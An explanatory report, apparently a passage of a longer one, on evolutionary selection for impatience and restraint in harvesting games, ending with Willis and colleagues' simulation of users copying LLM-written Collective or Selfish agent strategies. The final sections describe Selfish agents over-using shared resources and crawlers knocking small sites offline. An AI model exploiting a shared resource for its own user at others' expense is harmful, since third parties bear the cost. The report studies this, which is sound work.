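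The number of Sheriffs changes as well. When Sheriffs are common, impatient Farmers spread, Sheriffs collect less from each meeting, and their numbers fall. Patient Farmers then recover, which makes being a Sheriff advantageous again. In the example, the population settles at one Sheriff for every eleven Farmers, and about 61% of the Farmers are impatient. If Farmers can have any discount factor between 0 and 1, they evolve to about 0.76, according to an approximation that Levine and colleagues use, while Sheriffs still evolve to 1.

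The population would do best with the opposite arrangement. Patient Farmers would plant the right amount, and completely impatient Sheriffs would spend nothing on punishment, which only moves wheat between people. In the example, the average total would rise from 1.25 bushels to 1.39 if about three in eight people were Sheriffs, because more people would then meet someone of the other type and receive the gain g.

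In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation protected an agreement that benefited both sides. A Sheriff uses a threat to take wheat.

### What others have to know

An impatient Farmer gains only if Sheriffs know about the impatience. Levine and colleagues prove that this holds beyond their example. A fully patient player already tries to maximise the total that reproduction depends on, so an impatient one can do better only if other players treat the two differently.

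Patient people could pretend to be impatient, which would make the signal worthless. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (2011), avoids this by hiding a player's behaviour from others until the end of that player's life. Sheriffs then use that behaviour to infer how patient the player's children are, since children inherit their parent's patience. An impatient mother harms her own reproduction by planting too little, but Sheriffs demand less from her children.

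The earlier version also describes changes to the game that would remove or weaken the advantage. If punishment came in the same period as the payment, both kinds of Farmer would face the same demand, and patient ones would always do better. The advantage also disappears if Sheriffs have to set both their spending and their demand before they learn how patient the Farmer is. If they have to set only their spending in advance, the advantage is weaker but remains.

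### Which harvesters multiply on a shared stock

The same kind of selection can act on the fishery with two users, where an impatient user (discount factor 0.5) lands more than a patient one (0.9) with either type of neighbour. Beside a patient neighbour, the impatient user lands 0.110 a year and the patient user 0.103. Beside an impatient neighbour, they land 0.061 and 0.045 respectively.

The calculations below are new to this report. Suppose a large population divides into pairs, each with its own stock. Users reproduce, or attract imitators, in proportion to their steady catch, and their offspring or imitators take on their discount factor. Stocks settle much faster than the mix of types changes, and the number of pairs stays fixed.

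When users are paired at random, impatient users catch more than patient ones whichever type their neighbour is, so patient users die out. If impatient users start at 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about 56 generations and 99% about 19 generations later. The average catch meanwhile falls by about 41%. Selection depends on success relative to others, so a type can spread even as it makes everyone poorer.

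Patience can survive if similar users tend to share a stock. Suppose each user has a partner of the same type with probability r, and otherwise a random partner.

Suppose first that nearly everyone is patient. A patient user catches 0.103. A rare impatient user meets another impatient one with probability r and a patient one otherwise, so it catches

0.061r + 0.110(1 − r).

When nearly everyone is patient, a rare impatient user catches less than 0.103 if r is above about 0.14. When nearly everyone is impatient, a rare patient user catches 0.103r + 0.045(1 − r), which exceeds 0.061 only if r is above about 0.28. The second threshold is higher because a patient user loses more by having an impatient neighbour than an impatient user gains by having a patient one.

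| Extra chance of meeting one's own type | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Everyone becomes impatient |
| Between 0.14 and 0.28 | The outcome depends on the starting mix |
| Above 0.28 | Everyone becomes patient |

At r = 0.2, for example, patient users take over only if they start as more than about 63% of the population.

If users inherited patience like a gene and always shared a stock with a first cousin, r would be 0.125 and selection would favour impatience. With half-siblings, r would be 0.25 and the outcome would depend on history. With full siblings, r would be 0.5 and selection would favour patience. Neighbours who copied one another could produce similar clustering without being related.

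The two-type calculation understates how far impatience can go. If k is a user's catch as a multiple of what both users leave in the water, user i's steady catch at this rate of regrowth is

k_i/(1 + k_i + k_j)².

A small increase in k_i, starting from equal values of k, raises user i's catch in proportion to 1, and the same increase in k_j lowers it in proportion to 2k. If small differences in patience can arise, selection therefore pushes k upwards as long as 2rk is below 1. With random pairing r is zero, so this never stops. Each slightly less patient type replaces the last, and the discount factor falls towards zero. With some clustering, it settles at

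4r/(1 + 2r),

which is 0.4 for first cousins, 0.67 for half-siblings and 1 for full siblings.

### How secrecy reverses the result

The shared stock also resembles the Farmer–Sheriff game in what users need to know about each other. The catches above assume that each user knows its neighbour's discount factor and adjusts its harvest accordingly. Suppose instead that the common type cannot tell who is patient, so it harvests the same share of the stock whoever its neighbour is. A rare user of the other type still chooses the best harvest given its own patience.

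| Common type and its fixed share | Catch of the common type | Catch of the rare type |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, takes 35.5% | 0.103 | Impatient, 0.078 |
| Impatient, takes 42.9% | 0.061 | Patient, 0.081 |

A patient population now resists invasion by impatient users, and patience can also spread when rare, even with random pairing. An impatient user still damages the stock, but its patient neighbour no longer cuts back in response. Secrecy may be hard to maintain in a real fishery, because neighbours can learn from each other's catches.

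Selection also favours patience when each agent has its own stock. Patient owners get a larger steady catch than impatient ones, so if reproduction depended on catch, they would take over even without clustering.

*ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (Bernhard, Grognard and colleagues, 2010) models a related conflict among animals that live on an exhaustible food supply and divide their time between feeding and laying eggs over a season. The best plan for the population saves some of the food, but a greedy mutant can invade by eating what the others save. The strategy that results from this threat conserves less.

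The fishery calculation shows which type catches more when the number of pairs is fixed, so it leaves out one source of feedback. A depleted stock might support fewer users, which would give it time to recover. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) includes this effect by letting the number of harvesters depend on the state of the resource. When the resource renews itself faster than the most restrained harvesters use it but more slowly than the greediest do, it is not obvious in advance whether selection leads to ruin.

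### Users who copy successful agents

People can copy each other's choice of software agent, even though the agents themselves do not reproduce. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Richard Willis and colleagues simulated this copying with strategies written by the language models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into code. They instructed the model to take either a Collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. Running code takes much less computation than asking a model to choose every move, so they could test groups of up to 256.

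The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each, and saw only how many other players had cooperated, not which ones:

- In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 grows to 2, which all players share equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the players contribute, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1.
- The common-pool game uses the renewable stock from the start of this report.

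Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user's agent plays at least four games in random groups. The user then compares results with one other random user and may copy that user's choice. The probability of copying is

1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the other user's score minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who finds that someone else scored 0.2 higher copies them 55% of the time, and one who finds someone 0.2 lower still copies them 45% of the time. Selection is therefore weak in any one generation, but it acts over 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes keep every option available.

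The table shows averages from the end of 100 simulations. Group welfare is 0% at the lowest total the players could earn together and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective agent | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
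| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, most users end up with Selfish agents and the groups do badly in all three games. In groups of four, agents largely preserve the common pool, although 44% of users choose a Selfish agent.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and others copy their success. But one of their own tests gives reason to doubt that luck is the main cause. When they let each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groupings, the share of Collective users hardly changed.

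A simpler explanation is that an agent gives up less by showing restraint in a small group. A contribution of 1 to the public good returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In a small group, one agent's behaviour also has more effect on strategies that respond to the number of cooperators. A conditional cooperator can reward three partners for cooperating, but in a group of 64 it can barely change the number of cooperators the others see.

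### Why a Selfish agent may still look ahead

These simulations concern selection for restraint but do not directly compare long and short planning horizons, because every strategy faces the same 20 rounds and a Selfish one can take all of them into account. In a separate test with seven rounds, Selfish strategies from all three models usually defected in the last round, when nothing remained to protect, so they were at least responding to how much of the game was left.

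An agent's attitude can differ greatly from its results. Groups of four Gemini agents, for example, preserved the stock well at any mix of Collective and Selfish strategies. In groups of this size, 84% of users of the common pool ended up with Gemini, divided almost equally between the two attitudes. When Willis and colleagues made selection stronger, fewer users chose a Collective agent, but group welfare rose because more users switched to Gemini.

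Gemini's advantage did not carry over to large groups. In the common-pool game with 64 players, even groups made up entirely of its Collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did much better at that size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have picked the wrong model for a resource with many users.

### What users and developers select for

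In the simulation, users know their own payoffs and can ask others about theirs, but they do not see the strategies that produced them. This seems realistic for a busy user of a software assistant. An agent that sends twice as many requests to a shared server may finish first, while other people's agents bear most of the delay. Its user sees a quick result and recommends the agent.

Something like this has already happened with data. Willis and colleagues cite automated crawlers that collected training data for language models so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting websites offline. The crawlers' operators got the data, and the websites and their other visitors had to deal with the outages.

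Developers also choose among versions of an agent before release, often by testing one agent at a time. A test that gives the agent its own budget resembles a fishery with separate stocks. It can favour an agent that saves for later steps, because that agent benefits from everything it saves. But developers cannot tell from such a test, or from success on long tasks (which METR's time horizon measures), whether the agent would leave anything for others.

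Unlike a single user, a developer has a reason to care whether its agents show restraint. If its agents make up 60% of the traffic on a server, about 60% of the delay that a greedy agent causes may fall on the developer's own customers, compared with almost none if they make up 2%. This reason applies only if customers notice the delay and blame the right company. The simulation is not a test of this argument, because its users choose independently.

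Instructions are a weak remedy on their own. In the common-pool game, the strategies that models wrote when asked to be "collective" behaved more like the Selfish set than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". A well-meaning user could unknowingly pick the wrong word, and one who picks the right word may abandon it after seeing that a selfish agent earns more.

Willis and colleagues recommend that developers run groups of their own agents together before release, varying the group size and the share of Selfish instructions. Developers can also read a strategy in code and reject it before an agent uses it. Willis and colleagues suggest that designers of the shared system use reputations, communication between agents, or limits on what agents can do, though researchers have only begun to test which of these work for language models.

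They also acknowledge that their simulated users have no brand loyalty, pay nothing to switch, and care only about payoffs. Real users might change agents more slowly or refuse a greedy one on principle. The results therefore indicate which way copying pushes a population, but not how quickly a real market would move.

A fixed quota for each user would change which agents people copy. An agent that used up its quota early would leave its own user waiting, so that user would have little success to report to others.
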